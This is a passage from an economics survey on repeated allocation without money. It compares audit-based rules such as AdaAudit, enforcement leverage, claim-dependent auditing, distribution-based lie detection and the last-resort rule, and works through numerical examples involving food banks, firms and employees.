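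The number of audits grows very slowly with T. With five claimants and evenly spread values, V is k/6, so the principal audits the winner with probability 6/k when k rounds remain. Leaving aside the cap at 100%, the expected number of audits is

6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T),

and the sum in brackets grows like the natural logarithm of T. With the cap, she makes about 37 audits in 1,000 rounds, 51 in 10,000 and 65 in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in length adds only 14, because the extra rounds come at the beginning, when claimants have the most to lose.

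The factor of 6 depends on how much winners value the item. A claimant who wins a share q of rounds adds q/μ to it, where μ/q is their average value when they win. Someone who usually won with a value near zero would need many audits for little welfare. Dai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that at least one claimant always values the item at c or more, so nobody wins with a lower value under honest reporting. Each claimant then adds at most 1/c. The same limit applies if the principal refuses to allocate the item to anyone reporting less than c.

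This derivation treats V as a known constant, but V also depends on what the other claimants do near the end. To allow for that, the proof in Dai and colleagues needs an audit probability 1 + K² times as high, or 26 times for five claimants. The total for 10,000 rounds then rises from 51 audits to about 800, not far below the 1,000 of the fixed 10% rule, but the loss is guaranteed to be at most K² = 25 instead of 200. Over 100,000 rounds, the total is roughly 1,200 audits, compared with 10,000 under the fixed rule.

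Dai and colleagues show two limits that hold even when the principal knows the distributions. In some cases, she must lose an amount proportional to K, whatever rule she uses. For some distributions, her loss also grows at least as fast as √(T/log T) if she makes fewer than a certain constant number of audits on average. Both limits exist because she audits only after the award and can't punish misreports directly. Nobody knows whether a constant number of audits, independent of T, could keep the loss from growing with T.

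### Checking those with the least to lose

The adaptive rule most often audits the winners who expect to gain the least from future allocations, though they have done nothing to deserve the extra scrutiny. Such a winner may be old or ill, or may run a small charity whose funding is about to end.

South faces more audits per truck than North, but the two face almost the same number per year. With 52 weeks left, North expects 5.5 a week under the first-best, or 286 in total, and South expects 2 a week, or 104. If the principal allows for a lie that gains 10, she audits 3.5% of North's awards and 9.6% of South's. Because North wins three weeks in four and South only one, North has a 2.6% chance of an audit in any given week and South a 2.4% chance.

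North and South also lose the same amount on average from mistaken audits. If 2% of audits wrongly condemn an honest winner, the expected loss per award is 0.035 × 0.02 × 286 = 0.2 for North and 0.096 × 0.02 × 104 = 0.2 for South. The losses are equal because each one's audit probability is inversely proportional to what it would lose if eliminated.

This defence is weaker if the audits themselves are a burden. A week of audit paperwork uses up a larger share of South's benefit from winning, because South wins less often. A claimant who has done nothing wrong may also object to being treated with more suspicion because of their prospects. The principal could audit both food banks at 9.6%, but that would nearly double the number of audits, from 5 to 9.6 per 100 weeks. Paying the food banks for the time audits take would meet the first objection but not the second, and she may be unable to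 pay.

### Inspecting past offenders more often

Many inspectorates decide how closely to check people based on their records. This is impossible under Dai and colleagues' rule, because the principal eliminates anyone proven to have lied, so everyone who remains has a clean record. In Harrington's 1988 model of environmental enforcement, the regulator keeps offenders in the scheme and inspects them more often.

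Harrington wanted to explain why firms often obeyed pollution rules when punishment was weak. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance. In Harrington's model, which Cason and Gangadharan (2006) set out in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, the regulator puts firms into two groups.

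| | Good group | Bad group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Effect of an inspection on group membership | A violator moves to the bad group | A compliant firm returns to the good group with 90% probability |

Suppose compliance costs 200 per period and the discount factor is 0.9. In the bad group, a violation costs only 150 in expected fines, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate. But compliance also gives the firm a 45% chance of returning to the good group, where it can violate at an expected cost of 10. The firm's total expected future costs are about 877 in the bad group and 599 in the good group, so that chance is worth about 112 today. The firm complies because this exceeds the 50 it would save by violating. Economists call this effect enforcement leverage. If a compliant firm had only a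 10% chance of returning, that chance would be worth too little to offset the savings, and the firm would violate in both groups.

The firm complies only while it is in the bad group, which is about 31% of the time. With the same fines and no movement between groups, it would never comply. Harrington's scheme is useful to a regulator who can make few inspections and can't raise fines, but it doesn't make firms honest in general. Firms with compliance costs below 10 always comply, and those with very high costs never do.

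Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who chose repeatedly whether to comply. With the numbers above, the model predicts 0% compliance in the good group and 100% in the bad group, and the students complied 11% and 63% of the time. The difference was in the predicted direction, but many participants did not respond fully to the prospect of returning to the good group. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's result also depends heavily on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their costs. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

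Field evidence suggests that firms care about which group they might end up in. Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*, studied an unexpected increase in penalties for Florida plants with "priority violations", a status that brings closer scrutiny. All the state's plants cut emissions afterwards, including those without that status.

A principal without fines could copy this design with a watch list. She would list a claimant after one proven lie, audit every later award to them, and eliminate them after a second lie. This would barely deter the first lie, because being listed doesn't lower a claimant's odds of winning with honest reports and only takes away the chance to lie again. If the principal audits 5% of other awards, a claimant could expect to win about 20 times by lying before being listed. To deter the first lie, she would also have to lower listed claimants' odds of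 winning.

The list is less harsh on a claimant who fails one faulty audit, but only if they can get off it again. With a 2% error rate and an audit after every award, an honest claimant on a permanent list would last 50 awards on average before a second mistake eliminated them. Cason and Gangadharan describe the same flaw in Greenberg's 1984 model, which adds a third group that firms can never leave. If inspectors sometimes mistake compliant firms for violators, every firm eventually ends up there.

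### Auditing by the size of the claim

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) lets the audit probability depend on what a person claims. Its main example is the US Supplemental Security Income program, which pays monthly cash only to applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets and can't verify every application. The agency announces how often it will audit each type of claim. Applicants then decide what to report, and the agency fines those it catches lying.

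In one of their examples, honest applicants receive 1 if they are the lower type and 2 if they are the higher type, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher type is 4. If the agency audits the higher claim with probability p, the lie is worth 2 − 4p on average, which is more than the honest payment of 1 unless p is at least 25%. In general, the agency can limit the average value of a lie to u by auditing each claim with probability (payment − u)/penalty. The 1/V rule has the same form, with a payment of 1, a penalty of V and u equal to zero.

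A principal who knows the distributions can audit less often. The 1/V rule assumes that every lie could gain 1, but a modest overstatement gains less. With four claimants and evenly spread values, a liar who wins with a report of r gains at most about 0.47 × r per win, net of the rounds they would have won honestly. The principal can therefore audit a winner who reported r with probability 0.47 × r/V. Winners report 0.8 on average, so she needs only about 38% as many audits as under the 1/V rule.

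Das and colleagues also let the agency see the overall pattern of claims before it sets the audit probabilities, so it could, for instance, respond to a surge of high claims. They find that the agency gains nothing from this flexibility under certain conditions, one of which is that each applicant is too small to change the pattern. Dai and colleagues instead adjust audits to how much each winner has left to lose, which saves most of their audits.

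The two papers also differ in which equilibrium they guarantee. Das and colleagues assume that applicants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency. In the example, a lower-type applicant is indifferent between lying and honesty at exactly 25%, so the agency has to assume that they lie. Any probability slightly above 25% prevents this, but a smaller one still above 25% would always be better for the agency. The agency can therefore get as close as it likes to the best result without ever reaching it.

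For repeated allocation, Dai and colleagues' fixed-probability rule passes this stricter test because its bound covers every equilibrium. For their adaptive rule, they prove only that a good equilibrium exists. That rule sets audit probabilities on the assumption that claimants will mostly be honest. If claimants instead expected widespread lying, they would value their own future awards less, and audits as rare as 1 in 200 might no longer keep them honest.

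## Estimating winning chances when claimants can distort the estimate

To match audits to what each winner stands to lose, the principal has to know what the winner expects from the remaining rounds. That depends on the distributions of all the claimants' values, which she often doesn't know. She can try to estimate that expectation while the scheme runs, but the data come from the claimants, and some of them gain if her estimates are wrong. Dai and colleagues designed a rule for this situation, AdaAudit, in which the claimants help correct her estimates.

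### Why past wins are an unsafe guide

AdaAudit relies on each claimant's number of wins, which depends only on who received the item. The principal could instead average the values each claimant reports, but claimants can easily inflate those. When everyone is honest, winners value the item at c or more, so a claimant who wins a share q of rounds gains at least q × c per round on average. With q = 20% and c = 0.5, that is at least 0.1.

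If every claimant were honest, a number of wins proportional to log T, where T is the number of rounds, would be enough to estimate the chances of winning to within a factor of two. The estimate would fall outside that range with probability about 1/T, or 0.01% in a scheme with 10,000 rounds.

Claimants who plan ahead can make a badly wrong estimate much more likely, because they can see how the estimate is developing. Dai and colleagues describe a claimant who stays honest for the first half of the principal's data collection, then calculates the chance, Y, that the final estimate will be badly wrong given what has happened so far. Y is usually tiny, and the claimant remains honest. But if chance events have pushed Y to 1/√T or more, the claimant manipulates the second half, and the principal can no longer draw any conclusions about the result.

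Y averages at most 1/T over all possible first halves, but it can still reach 1/√T in a fraction 1/√T of cases, since the product of the two is 1/T. The principal therefore has to allow for a failure chance of about 1/√T instead of 1/T, which with 10,000 rounds is 1% instead of 0.01%. If a failure could cause a loss of up to 1 in every round, the expected loss from failures would rise from at most 1 to as much as 100.

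Claimants have a reason to want their chances of winning overestimated, because the audit probability falls as the estimate rises. A claimant whose estimate is ten times too high is audited a tenth as often as intended and may then gain by lying.

### The mechanism step by step

AdaAudit runs as follows in each round.

1. Every claimant reports a value. If the highest report is below c, nobody gets the item. Otherwise it goes to the claimant with the highest report.
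2. If the principal has no estimate of the winner's odds yet, she audits the win. If she has an estimate, she audits with a probability that depends on it.
3. If an audit shows that the winner overstated their value, she eliminates them. Everyone else now has better odds, so she discards all her estimates and starts counting wins again from zero.
4. If the winner passes the audit and has no estimate, she divides their wins since the count began by the number of rounds since then, and publishes the result.
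5. Any claimant can flag the new estimate as wrong. If nobody does, it stands until the next elimination. If someone does, she withdraws it, keeps auditing every win by that claimant, and publishes a new estimate after the next one.

A flag doesn't restart the count, so each new estimate uses more rounds than the one before. The principal does not punish claimants for understating their value.

With K claimants, k rounds left and estimated odds q̂, the audit probability in step 2 is

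4 × (1 + K²) / (k × q̂ × c),

or 100% if that is smaller.

While the principal is still estimating a claimant's odds of winning, she audits every one of their wins, so the claimant can't safely raise the estimate by exaggerating. Luck could still distort the estimate, and flags help with that. In the equilibrium that Dai and colleagues study, rivals flag an estimate that is more than four times the true odds, and the claimant flags one that is less than a quarter of them.

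For a claimant whose true odds are 20%, any estimate between 5% and 80% stands. If they win the first round, the estimate is 100%, and their rivals flag it. If their first win comes between rounds 2 and 20, the estimate is between 50% and 5%, and nobody flags it. If it comes later, the estimate is below 5%, and the claimant flags it. The first win settles the estimate 79% of the time, and the principal needs about 1.3 audits per claimant on average.

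### Who has a reason to flag

If a claimant's estimated chance of winning is far too high, the principal rarely audits them, so they can often overstate their value and take items that rivals would have won. Rivals therefore object to high estimates, and one objection is enough to withdraw an estimate, even if other rivals stay silent.

A claimant whose estimate is far too low faces too many audits, and Dai and colleagues argue that this gives them a reason to flag it. That reason is weaker than the rivals', because in the model an accurate audit does an honest claimant no harm, and extra audits only take away a chance to lie. Flagging also leads the principal to audit every win until a new estimate stands. In practice, audits take up a claimant's time, which would strengthen the motive to flag. If the claimant doesn't flag, the principal pays for unnecessary audits, but lying becomes no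 more attractive.

A claimant loses nothing by flagging, so it could also flag every estimate of a rival's odds, even the accurate ones. This wastes the principal's effort, and it can harm an honest rival if audits are fallible. If audits wrongly condemn an honest winner 1% of the time, an honest rival audited after every win will last 100 wins on average, and the claimant will then have one fewer competitor.

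### Why some claimants will still lie

When the principal knows the distributions, the revelation principle usually lets economists consider only rules under which truth is an equilibrium. Whatever strategy a claimant would use under some complicated rule, the principal can use it on their behalf once they have told her the truth. But she must know what that strategy is, and it depends on the distributions. A rule that works for all distributions would have to make truth the best report whatever the other claimants' values were.

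Dai and colleagues show with a small example that no such rule can also maximise welfare. One claimant always values the item at 1/3 and the other always at 2/3, but the principal doesn't know which is which. The first-best allocation gives every item to the claimant with the higher value, so the other gets nothing by being honest. If the lower-value claimant also reports 2/3, the principal can't tell them apart. In a single round, that claimant can then win with probability 1/2, for an expected gain of 1/6. Repeating the allocation doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because elimination takes away nothing the claimant would have won by being honest.

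AdaAudit therefore allows a few lies but limits the loss they cause. In this example, the claimant with the lower value overstates it, wins once, fails the audit and is excluded. The total loss is 1/3, however long the scheme runs.

### A simpler game as a proof device

Finding an equilibrium of AdaAudit directly would be hard because a claimant's report could depend on every past report, audit and flag, so Dai and colleagues first analyse a simpler game with three restrictions.

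- A claimant's report can depend only on their current value, the round number and the set of claimants who remain.
- A claimant can't overstate their value as long as an audit probability below 100% would be enough to deter them.
- Anyone who wins by overstating is out at once.

This game has no estimates, flags or audits. As under the fixed-probability rule, an honest claimant loses only the rounds that rivals win by overstating, and here each rival can do this only once. In equilibrium, each claimant therefore gets at least their share of the first-best minus K. The claimants can't get more than the first-best in total, so no claimant can exceed their share by more than K × (K − 1). With five claimants (K = 5), each ends up at most 5 below their share and at most 20 above it. The total loss is therefore at most K², or 25.

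The next step is to show that these payoffs carry over to AdaAudit. If everyone flags as described, any claimant who is free to overstate in the simple game would certainly be audited under AdaAudit, so the same people leave at the same time in both.

Finally, Dai and colleagues check that the forbidden moves don't benefit the claimant. Write μ for the claimant's first-best share per round and p for the audit probability. A lie gains at most 1 in the current round, and if the principal misses it, the claimant can expect at most kμ + 20 from the remaining k rounds. An honest claimant can expect at least kμ − 5. The lie therefore can't benefit the claimant if p × kμ is at least 1 + 5 + 20 = 26, which explains the 1 + K² in the audit formula. The factor of 4 allows for an unflagged estimate that is up to four times too high.

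In the resulting equilibrium, no claimant wins by overstating while their expected first-best share of the remaining rounds is worth more than K. If each of five claimants expects at least 0.1 per round, such wins can happen only in the last 50 rounds.

Claimants sometimes also understate their value. Near the end, a claimant might let a lying rival win, because the principal will then eliminate the rival and improve everyone else's odds. The claimant loses at least c each time, and the possible gain is limited because the principal can eliminate each rival only once. Dai and colleagues prove that claimants give up at most 2K³/c wins this way on average, or 500 with five claimants and c = 0.5. The bound on the loss covers these rounds, but understating also distorts the win counts, so the principal may need extra audits to get an estimate that nobody flags.

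### What the guarantee costs

For any distributions that satisfy the condition on c, AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which the loss is at most K² and the expected number of audits is of order K³ × log T / c. Suppose five claimants each have estimated odds of 0.2, c is 0.5 and the scheme runs for 10,000 rounds. The audit probability is then

4 × 26 / (k × 0.2 × 0.5) = 1,040 / k.

| Rounds left | Chance that the principal audits the winner |
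|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.4% |
| 5,000 | 20.8% |
| 2,000 | 52% |
| 1,040 or fewer | 100% |

The principal makes about 2,350 audits before the last 1,040 rounds and then audits every award, for a total of about 3,400. Producing the estimates adds only about six audits. Eliminations restart the count, but in equilibrium they happen so late that she is already auditing every award.

The fixed-probability rule limits the loss to K(K − 1)/p, so it needs p = 80% to guarantee the same limit of 25.

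| Rounds | Audits under AdaAudit | Audits at a fixed 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 3,400 | 8,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,800 | 80,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,200 | 800,000 |

The fixed rule loses less in schemes shorter than about 2,400 rounds. A food bank network that allocates one truck a day would take more than six years to run that many rounds.

These totals assume accurate estimates and mostly honest claimants. An estimate that stands can still be off by a factor of four, so the opening audit probability for a claimant whose true chance of winning is 20% can be anywhere from 2.6% to 41.6%. The constants in the proof are also much larger than those in the table. With five claimants and c = 0.5, the proven limit on audits exceeds the number of rounds in schemes shorter than roughly 100,000 rounds, so it is uninformative for them.

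### Losses and audits that no rule can avoid

Dai and colleagues use an example to show why a loss proportional to K is sometimes unavoidable. One claimant always values the item at 2/3. In each round, each of the others values it at 1 with probability 1/(8T) and at 1/3 otherwise, so each has only about a one in eight chance of ever valuing it at 1 during the scheme.

If the principal always served these rare needs, an honest claimant could expect about 0.125 in total. The proof shows that if the rule is close to the first-best, a claimant who pretends to have the rare need wins at least once with probability at least 50%. This is worth at least 1/6 (about 0.167) to someone with a value of 1/3, who loses almost nothing by being eliminated afterwards. The principal must therefore either serve some impostors or refuse some claimants with real needs, and the total loss is at least (K − 1)/64.

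With K = 5 claimants, the limit is 0.06 and AdaAudit's guarantee is 25, about 400 times larger. The guarantee also grows faster, with K² rather than K. Nobody has closed this gap, even for the simple game without estimates or audits.

A second result concerns the number of audits. One claimant always values the item at 2/3. In a third of rounds another claimant values it at 1, and in the rest at 1/3. Over 10,000 rounds, the second claimant has about 3,333 high-value rounds, but this number typically varies by about 47 by chance. They can therefore claim a high value in about 33 extra rounds without standing out. Each extra win is worth 1/3 to them and lowers welfare by the same amount, because the other claimant values the item more. If the principal punished totals that were 33 too high, she would often punish honest claimants too.

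If she makes too few audits, her loss therefore grows at least in proportion to √(T/log T). The minimum loss is about eight times as large over a million rounds as over 10,000. In the proof, "too few" means an average of less than about 0.0004 audits per run of the scheme, or one audit in every 2,700 runs. The result rules out schemes with practically no audits, but it leaves a wide gap between that threshold and the thousands of audits that AdaAudit makes.

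### Audits that give wrong answers

A winner who knows an audit is coming may be able to influence it. Dai and colleagues model this by letting the winner shift the audited value up or down by as much as σ. AdaAudit keeps the same guarantees on the loss and on the order of the number of audits, and the principal doesn't need to know σ. Every claimant adds σ to their report because they can make the audit agree. If two claimants have values of 0.7 and 0.6 and σ is 0.1, they report 0.8 and 0.7, and the item still goes to the claimant with the higher value.

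This works only if everyone can shift the result equally. If the claimant with a value of 0.6 could shift it by 0.2 and the other could not shift it at all, the first would report 0.8 and take the item. Dai and colleagues leave such differences for future work.

Random errors do more damage. If an audit is wrong with probability ε, AdaAudit's loss is of order K² + ε × (K³/c) × T log T. The strategies are then only an approximate equilibrium, and a claimant could gain up to the order of the second term by deviating. When ε is 1/√T or less, both the loss and the possible gain are at most about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors of K and c.

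In the example, those factors bring the second term to about 230,000 before constants at an error rate of 1%, although the scheme can't produce more than 10,000 in total. The bound becomes informative only when fewer than about one audit in 2,300 is wrong.

This problem affects the mechanism as well as the proof. In the example, each claimant is audited about 470 times before the last 1,040 rounds. If 1% of audits wrongly condemn an honest winner, an honest claimant has less than a 1% chance of lasting that long, and the principal will probably run out of claimants. At an error rate of 0.01%, she would wrongly eliminate about 7% of honest claimants by the end.

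She could get from the first rate to the second by ordering another audit before eliminating anyone. If the two audits err independently, both will wrongly condemn the same award only once in 10,000 cases, and she will need about one extra audit per hundred. If the same misleading paperwork fools both auditors, the second audit adds little. Das and colleagues, who study audits of benefit claims, also leave noisy verification as an open problem.

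### What has to hold for the good equilibrium

The K² bound is guaranteed for only one equilibrium, so it relies on claimants playing that equilibrium's strategies. Lin and colleagues similarly criticize money-free schemes that assume known distributions for giving no guarantee if claimants depart from the equilibrium. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) notes that proving an equilibrium exists is weaker than proving that claimants who learn by trial and error will find it.

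The damage from a bad equilibrium has a limit, though. No estimate can exceed 100%, so in the example the audit probability never falls below 4 × 26 / (10,000 × 0.5), or 2.08%. The argument for the fixed rule then applies to every equilibrium and gives a maximum loss of 20/0.0208, or about 960. This limit grows in proportion to T, because a longer scheme starts with rarer audits. The principal can therefore be sure of losing less than a tenth of the most the scheme could produce, but she can't be sure of losing only 25.

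Flagging also requires claimants to know each other's distributions, at least roughly. Dai and colleagues argue that participants often know their peers better than an outside planner does. Regional food banks may well know which of them are usually short of food, and their knowledge can be rough, since an estimate stands unless it is off by more than a factor of four. The assumption is harder to defend for anonymous users of a shared computer or for a claimant who has just joined. If nobody knows a claimant's true odds, an estimate that is far too high can stand.

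Changing needs cause a different problem, because claimants can flag an estimate only when the principal publishes it. Suppose a food bank wins 40% of the time while its local factory is closed, and nobody flags that estimate. When the factory reopens, the food bank's true chance of winning falls to 5%. Its estimate is then eight times too high, and the principal audits it half as often as the proof requires. Nobody can object until an elimination resets the count. The principal could discard all estimates once a year with a few extra audits, but the proof doesn't cover this modification.

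The principal must also know T, because the audit probability depends on the number of rounds left. If she plans for 10,000 rounds and the claimants learn that the scheme will close after 5,000, she will be auditing only about 21% of awards when it closes. A claimant who expects 0.1 per round would gain from a lie worth 1 once fewer than about 48 rounds remained.

A random end could require fewer audits than a known one. If each round has a 0.01% chance of being the last, the same formula gives a constant audit probability of 10.4%, and the principal makes about 1,040 audits on average instead of 3,400. This calculation also goes beyond what Dai and colleagues prove.

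### Comparing claimants with each other

If all claimants draw their values from the same distribution, the principal may not need audits. *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi, 2022) studies a principal who must give each claimant a fixed share of T items and wants to maximize total value. She knows that the distribution is the same for everyone, but not what it is.

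Fixed shares don't remove the incentive to lie. Suppose two claimants have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each must receive half of 10,000 items. If both are honest, the item goes to the higher value in almost every round, and each gets a total value of 3,333. If one reports 1 whenever their value is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, they get the item in the half of rounds where they value it most, for a total of 3,750. The other claimant's total falls to 2,500.

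The mechanism of Yin and colleagues has two parts. The first part, which learns how to allocate, pools everyone's reports into one estimated distribution. It then calculates a bonus to add to each claimant's reports, so that everyone receives the right share when the item goes to the claimant with the highest report plus bonus. It updates the bonuses after 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, each time using all the reports so far.

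The second part checks for misreporting in every round by comparing the distribution of each claimant's reports with that of everyone else's. If the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold, the allocation stops for everyone.

A claimant can gain from lying by winning better items under the current bonuses or by misleading the principal into setting more favourable bonuses later. Yin and colleagues show that both gains are small as long as the claimant's reports look like everyone else's. As under a quota, such a claimant does best to save high reports for rounds in which their own value is high. With high probability, no claimant can gain more than order √(nT log(nT)) by lying when the others are honest, where n is the number of claimants. When everyone is honest, each claimant's loss compared with the best allocation is also of this order. The gain and the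 loss per round both approach zero as T grows.

The threshold has to be high enough that honest claimants rarely trigger it by chance, and the claimant can adjust their lies as they go. The published threshold is so high that the detector can't work in a short scheme. If the principal accepts a 5% risk of failure, the threshold stays above 1, the largest gap possible, until about round 20,000. The lie in the two-claimant example creates a gap of 0.5, which would trigger the detector only after about 86,000 rounds. To use the detector in a short scheme, a principal would have to choose a lower threshold by simulation and give up the formal guarantee.

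| | Yin and colleagues | AdaAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' distributions | The same for everyone | Can differ |
| Evidence of a lie | Reports unlike everyone else's | An audit |
| Punishment | The allocation stops for everyone | Elimination of the liar |
| Who gets the item | Claimants receive fixed shares | Whoever values it most |
| Loss | Order √(nT log(nT)) for each claimant | At most K² in total, in one equilibrium |
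| Audits | None | Order K³ × log T / c |

Stopping the allocation hurts the principal and the honest claimants as well as the liar. The principal has to be able to commit to stopping, which would be hard for Feeding America if one food bank's reports looked suspicious.

The detector works only if the claimants' values have identical distributions, because it treats any lasting difference between their reports as a sign of lying. North's values are 10 or 2 and South's are 8 or 1, so their honest reports alone create a gap of 0.5, as large as the gap from the lie in the example. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that claimants with different distributions would require a completely different way to detect lies. They also assume that the claimants' values in each round are independent of each other, although an item that one claimant finds valuable is often valuable to the others.

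## A principal who sees only results and cannot commit

Many principals can't audit a claim but find out later how the award turned out. A manager who gives a client to an employee who asked for the job can't check whether that employee had the time and skill for it, but a few months later she learns whether the work was good. A bad result is weak evidence of a false claim, because suitable employees sometimes fail and unsuitable ones sometimes succeed by luck. The manager may also be unable to commit to a rule, and her employees know she will drop it when it stops suiting her.

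*On selecting the right agent* (De Clippel, Eliaz and colleagues, 2021) shows when such a principal can get the first-best. In the model, a new task comes up every round, and two claimants each learn privately whether they are qualified for it. Each is qualified with probability θ, independently of the other claimant and of earlier rounds. They decide whether to apply, and the principal gives the task to one applicant or to nobody. A misreport is an application from an unqualified claimant. A qualified claimant succeeds with probability α and an unqualified one with a lower probability β. The principal earns 1 from a success and 0 otherwise, while a claimant earns 1 from getting the task, whatever the result. Everyone sees who applied, who got the task and whether it succeeded.

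Even an unqualified claimant sometimes succeeds, so the principal would rather choose one than leave the task undone. Her first-best is to choose a qualified claimant whenever there is one and an unqualified one otherwise. If both claimants applied only when qualified, some tasks would get no applicants. The first-best therefore needs exactly one claimant in each round to apply only when qualified, while the other applies whether or not it is qualified.

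### The last-resort rule

The principal tracks only which claimant failed most recently. That claimant becomes the last resort and applies every round, qualified or not. The other, whom de Clippel and colleagues call discerning, applies only when qualified. The principal chooses the discerning claimant if they apply and the last resort otherwise. The two swap roles if the discerning claimant fails and keep them if the last resort fails. Before anyone has failed, the principal assigns the roles arbitrarily.

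Suppose a manager uses this rule with two employees, Maya and Tom, and θ = 0.8, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. While Maya is discerning, she gets 80% of the tasks and Tom gets the rest. In 8% of rounds, Maya is qualified, gets the task and fails anyway, and Tom takes her place.

Let D be the total utility that the discerning claimant expects from this round onward, before learning whether they are qualified, and let R be the same total for the last resort. Then

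D = θ × [1 + δ(αD + (1 − α)R)] + (1 − θ) × δD

R = (1 − θ) × [1 + δR] + θ × δ(αR + (1 − α)D).

In the equation for D, the claimant is qualified with probability θ, gets the task, and keeps the role if the work succeeds. Otherwise they stay out and keep the role. In the equation for R, the claimant gets the task only when the other is unqualified, and moves up only when the other gets the task and fails. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

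D − R = (2θ − 1) / (1 − δ + 2θδ(1 − α)).

An unqualified discerning claimant who stays out can expect δD. Applying is worth 1 + δ(βD + (1 − β)R), because the work fails with probability 1 − β. Staying out is at least as good if

δ × (1 − β) × (D − R) ≥ 1.

This is the usual deterrence condition. The lie gains 1, it leads to punishment with probability 1 − β, and the punishment costs δ(D − R). Substituting for D − R and rearranging gives

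δ ≥ 1 / (β + 2θ(α − β)).

For Maya and Tom, the threshold is 1/(0.3 + 1.6 × 0.6) = 1/1.26, or about 0.79. At δ = 0.9, D is 6.23 and R is 3.77, so demotion loses them 2.46 tasks, or 2.21 discounted to today. An unqualified applicant is demoted 70% of the time and so expects to lose 1.55, more than the 1 gained by applying. A qualified applicant is demoted only 10% of the time and expects to lose 0.22, so they still apply.

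### Why no other rule needs less patience

The condition on δ is also necessary. If it fails, no rule gives the principal the first-best in a perfect public equilibrium, where everyone's behaviour depends only on public events and their own current information.

De Clippel and colleagues prove this by finding the harshest treatment compatible with the first-best. The principal can't shut a claimant out, because in some rounds that claimant will be the only qualified one. The worst she can do to Tom is keep him as the last resort, which gives him 20% of the tasks. She must also punish Maya when Maya fails, and since one of the two always gets the task, whatever she takes from Maya goes to Tom. This adds at least θ(1 − α)/(1 − β), or 11 percentage points, to Tom's share.

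The worst-treated claimant's discounted share of the tasks is at least 31%, and the best-treated claimant's is at most 69%. Deterring a lie requires a gap between them of at least (1 − δ)/(δ(1 − β)). This required gap shrinks as δ rises, and at δ = 0.79 it equals the largest available gap, 37 points. The last-resort rule uses the whole gap because it keeps the punished claimant at a disadvantage for as long as the other claimant's incentives allow.

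### Why abler claimants are easier to deter

An agent demoted to last resort gets a task only when the other claimant is unqualified, so demotion is worse when the rival is more likely to be qualified. The table keeps α = 0.9 and β = 0.3.

| Chance that each claimant is qualified (θ) | Tasks for the discerning claimant | Tasks for the last resort | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | None |
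| 0.6 | 60% | 40% | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 20% | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 0.72 |

At θ = 0.5, a claimant loses nothing by being demoted, so no amount of patience helps. Below 0.5, the last resort would get more tasks than the discerning claimant. Because failures are noisy evidence, θ must be well above 0.5 in practice. Here it must exceed 0.58, where β + 2θ(α − β) passes 1.

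A more able discerning claimant gets more tasks and so has more chances to fail, which ends the other's demotion sooner. A demotion lasts 16.7 rounds on average at θ = 0.6 and 12.5 at θ = 0.8, but the larger gap in tasks outweighs the shorter wait.

If the claimants' abilities differ, the sum of their abilities replaces 2θ in the condition. *On Selecting the Right Agent* (De Clippel, Eliaz and colleagues, 2020), the working paper behind the article, points out that a second claimant can be valuable even if they are much less able. A lone claimant always applies, because the principal has nobody else to choose. If Maya is the only claimant and is qualified for 75% of tasks, 75% of the tasks go to a qualified person. Adding Tom, who is qualified for only 45%, raises this to 86%, provided that both have a δ of at least 0.98.

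### A rule the principal wants to follow

The principal has no reason to break the last-resort rule, even if she cares only about today's task, so the claimants never need to threaten her. When Maya is discerning, her application shows that she is qualified and will succeed 90% of the time. Tom applies whether or not he is qualified, so he succeeds 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. The principal therefore prefers Maya if both apply, and would rather choose Tom than nobody if only he applies.

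Commitment would not help the principal either. The only obstacle to the first-best is the claimants' temptation to apply when unqualified, and committing to another rule would not let her punish them more harshly.

Permanent exclusion would eliminate both properties. If the manager barred Tom for good after a failure, Maya would have no rival and would apply for everything, so the success rate would fall from 87.6% under the first-best to 78%. The manager would also be tempted to break the ban if Maya were ever absent and Tom applied, because he would be better than nobody. The working paper concludes that a punished claimant must be able to recover. Under the last-resort rule, they recover when the other claimant fails.

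The rule does depend on the claimants' expectations. If Maya and Tom both applied every time, their applications would give the manager no information, so the manager might as well choose at random, and neither claimant would gain by holding back. This is also an equilibrium, with a success rate of 78%.

### Demoting honest claimants

In the good equilibrium, a discerning claimant applies only when qualified, so the principal knows that everyone she demotes told the truth and had bad luck. She demotes them anyway, because if she forgave failures, there would be no penalty for applying when unqualified.

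This doesn't hurt the principal, who gets the first-best in every round whichever claimant is the last resort. Unlike charges and quotas, it also doesn't lower the claimants' combined utility, since every task that one loses goes to the other. At δ = 0.9, the claimant who fails loses 2.21 tasks in today's terms and the other gains the same amount.

The losses also even out over time. Under the last-resort rule, Maya and Tom each spend about half of a long career in each role, so neither ends up with everything or nothing, whereas claimants eventually do under Guo and Hörner's rule. If the manager instead barred each employee after one failure, an honest discerning employee would last 12.5 rounds on average.

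Claimants of unequal ability may find the rule unfair. If Maya is qualified for 90% of tasks and Tom for 60%, she is discerning only 40% of the time, because she gets more tasks while discerning than Tom does and so fails more often. She still gets 60% of all tasks.

### Where the rule holds and where it breaks

The principal doesn't need to know the claimants' abilities. If each ability is private but above some minimum, the rule works for every combination of abilities as long as the condition holds at that minimum. The rule also works if claimants talk to each other. If Maya is unqualified, she does best to stay out whether or not she knows that Tom is qualified, because her application would win either way.

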